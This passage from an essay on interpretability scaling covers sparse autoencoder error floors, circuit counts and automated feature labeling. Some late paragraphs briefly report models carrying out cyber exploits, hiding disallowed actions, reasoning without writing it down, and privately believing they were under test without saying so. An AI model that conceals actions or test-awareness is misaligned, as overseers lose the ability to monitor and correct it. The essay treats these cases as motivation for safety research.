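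Open tools have since made the method available for other models. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe a library that handles models with up to 14 billion parameters and report the same two weaknesses.

### Bigger dictionaries and leftover error

If the unexplained remainder came only from missing features, larger dictionaries would eventually remove it. In the 18-layer model, a dictionary of 10 million features left a reconstruction error of 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. Haiku, a larger model, had an error of 21.7% even with 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey, reports the same pattern from earlier work on sparse autoencoders, where larger models needed more features to reach the same error.

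In 2024, OpenAI researchers fitted a formula for this error at one layer of GPT-4:

L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

Here n is the number of features in the dictionary and k is the number active at once. The first term falls as the dictionary grows. B(k) is a floor for any dictionary of this kind with k active features.

The floor makes a large difference to any forecast. If Haiku's error of 21.7% had no floor and α were 0.1, halving the error would take 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many features, roughly 30 billion in total. If the floor were 15%, the same increase would lower the error only to 18.4%.

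In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to 844 dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. They argue that activations lie on curved surfaces, which a sum of a few straight directions can only approximate. In experiments on 150 artificial surfaces, the number of dimensions governed how fast the error fell with dictionary size, while curvature governed the error left at the largest size. The evidence for a floor in the real models is weaker, because most layers had dictionaries of only two sizes, and the researchers could estimate a floor at only a handful of layers. The floor also depends on k and on the use of sparse linear dictionaries, so another kind of description might get below it.

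Adding entries to a dictionary doesn't always mean finding new concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models a dictionary that can use many entries for one common feature, for example by covering a circle with short arcs. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−1.5), and the error on a feature with n entries falls as n^(−0.2). The number of distinct features found then grows as the dictionary size to the power 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, so a dictionary ten times as large finds only 6.3 times as many.

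Ameisen and colleagues saw signs of this splitting in Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) studied a toy network where the number of meaningful features was known to be limited. The feature count leveled off when the training penalty on active features was strong enough, but kept growing when the penalty was weak. A rising feature count can therefore reflect the dictionary's settings as well as the model's contents.

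Error nodes also complicate counting. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that a worse dictionary leaves more information in the error node, which can make the circuit look smaller. The paper's circuits leave out error nodes and use dictionaries at only four points in the residual stream. One of them reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. These features show what information the model needs at those four points, but not how it computes that information between them.

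### Ten behaviors or a million

The equation gives very different totals depending on how the terms change after the first few. Suppose the core has 1,000 features, the first behavior adds 500 and the second adds 400, which is 80% as many, like the median pair of edge circuits. Under one assumption, the number levels off, and every later behavior also adds 400. Under the other, it falls as a power law:

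aᵢ = 500 · i^(−0.322)

This also gives 400 for the second behavior.

| Behaviors | Total if the additions level off | Total under the power law | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,100 | 4,200 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 401,000 | 80,000 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 million | 8.6 million | 46 |

For ten behaviors, the totals differ by less than the two refusal circuits did. For a million behaviors, Haiku's dictionary of 30 million features would be more than large enough under the power law, but far too small if the number of components added by each new behavior leveled off.

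The power law can give an absurd estimate when fitted to a different pair of starting tasks. The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 medium had 29 heads, and the colored objects task added three. Fitting a power law to those two numbers gives an exponent of about −3.3, so the sum converges and all possible behaviors together would need only about 34 heads. This can't be right, since Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit for predicting a later year in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the indirect object circuit.

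If the unit is fixed, the total is also limited. Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.6 million edges. If a typical circuit used 1.5% of them and further circuits followed either rule above, a few hundred behaviors would use every edge. Later behaviors would have to reuse those edges in new combinations. In the worst case that Merullo and colleagues describe, a model handles every task separately, and a full set of circuits is no easier to understand than the model itself.

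A better estimate would need circuits for a random sample of behaviors, found with the same method at the same faithfulness. The earlier estimate for prompts, based on components that appear only once, could then be used to predict roughly how many new components the next behavior will add. Circuits for tasks that researchers chose because they are easy to study can't reliably forecast this for the rest of a model's uses.

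### Is a complete account possible?

The case for complete enumeration starts from the fact that a model has a fixed number of neurons. If each one has a short description, the list of parts is finite however many behaviors there are. Cammarata takes roughly this view, arguing that researchers can study a network directly because they can already understand most of its neurons. Using neurons also avoids training a dictionary, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* showed to be unnecessary for at least some circuits. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that dictionaries clearly outperformed neurons, but they compared them by zeroing weakly active neurons on general text, not by ranking neurons for a particular behavior.

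A list of parts doesn't explain how they work together. Bushnaq and colleagues used adversarial ablation partly so that explanations of separate inputs could be combined into an account of the whole network, but they tested it on a model with only 67 million parameters.

Some part of a model may always remain unexplained, and two results give some support for this: the curved surfaces that Zaher and colleagues describe, and errors that build up across layers. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature, the effects one layer later were similar in the replacement model and the original, but the differences grew over further layers. Larger dictionaries did not fix this, and the size of the effects became less accurate. Because both results concern particular tools, they show that scaling up a dictionary may not be enough, but they don't show that a complete account is impossible.

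A third group thinks safety work can proceed with partial accounts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms. It now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have carried out real cyber exploits and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what the models were computing at the time. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes the written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Both reasons concern urgency and don't imply that a complete account is impossible.

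Tools that give only a partial account of a model have already been useful. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

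Whether a partial account is enough depends on the claim it has to support. Finding one dangerous behavior requires only an account of that behavior, or a reliable sign of it. Showing that a model has no hidden dangerous behavior would require knowing what all the remaining components can do, including the error nodes.

### What automated interpretation changes

AI systems can greatly reduce the time needed to describe components. If a person spent five minutes on each of Haiku's 30 million features, labeling them all would take 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 working years. Many AI agents can label features in parallel. Tigges and colleagues already use agents to write descriptions of neurons, and they test each description by how well it predicts when the neuron fires.

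Such tests matter because plausible labels are often wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labeled features from example texts, even on addition, where they could check every case. They took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" when it responded to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. An AI that reads the same examples could repeat the same mistake many times, so some of the effort this saves has to go toward experiments that check the labels.

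Explaining how features interact is more work than labeling them, because there are far more pairs than features. The 2,931 features that Ameisen and colleagues examined for two-digit addition in the 18-layer model form about 4.3 million pairs, and 30 million features form about 450 trillion. Most pairs probably don't matter, but the team found the connections across a whole model hard to interpret, partly because features also influence one another through attention. When they restricted the analysis to addition, they could understand most of the connections.

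Automation reduces the work of finding each term in the equation but doesn't change T(n). An AI could work with a much longer explanation than a person could, and answer questions about it. People would then depend on that AI's summaries and need a way to check them without reading the whole explanation.
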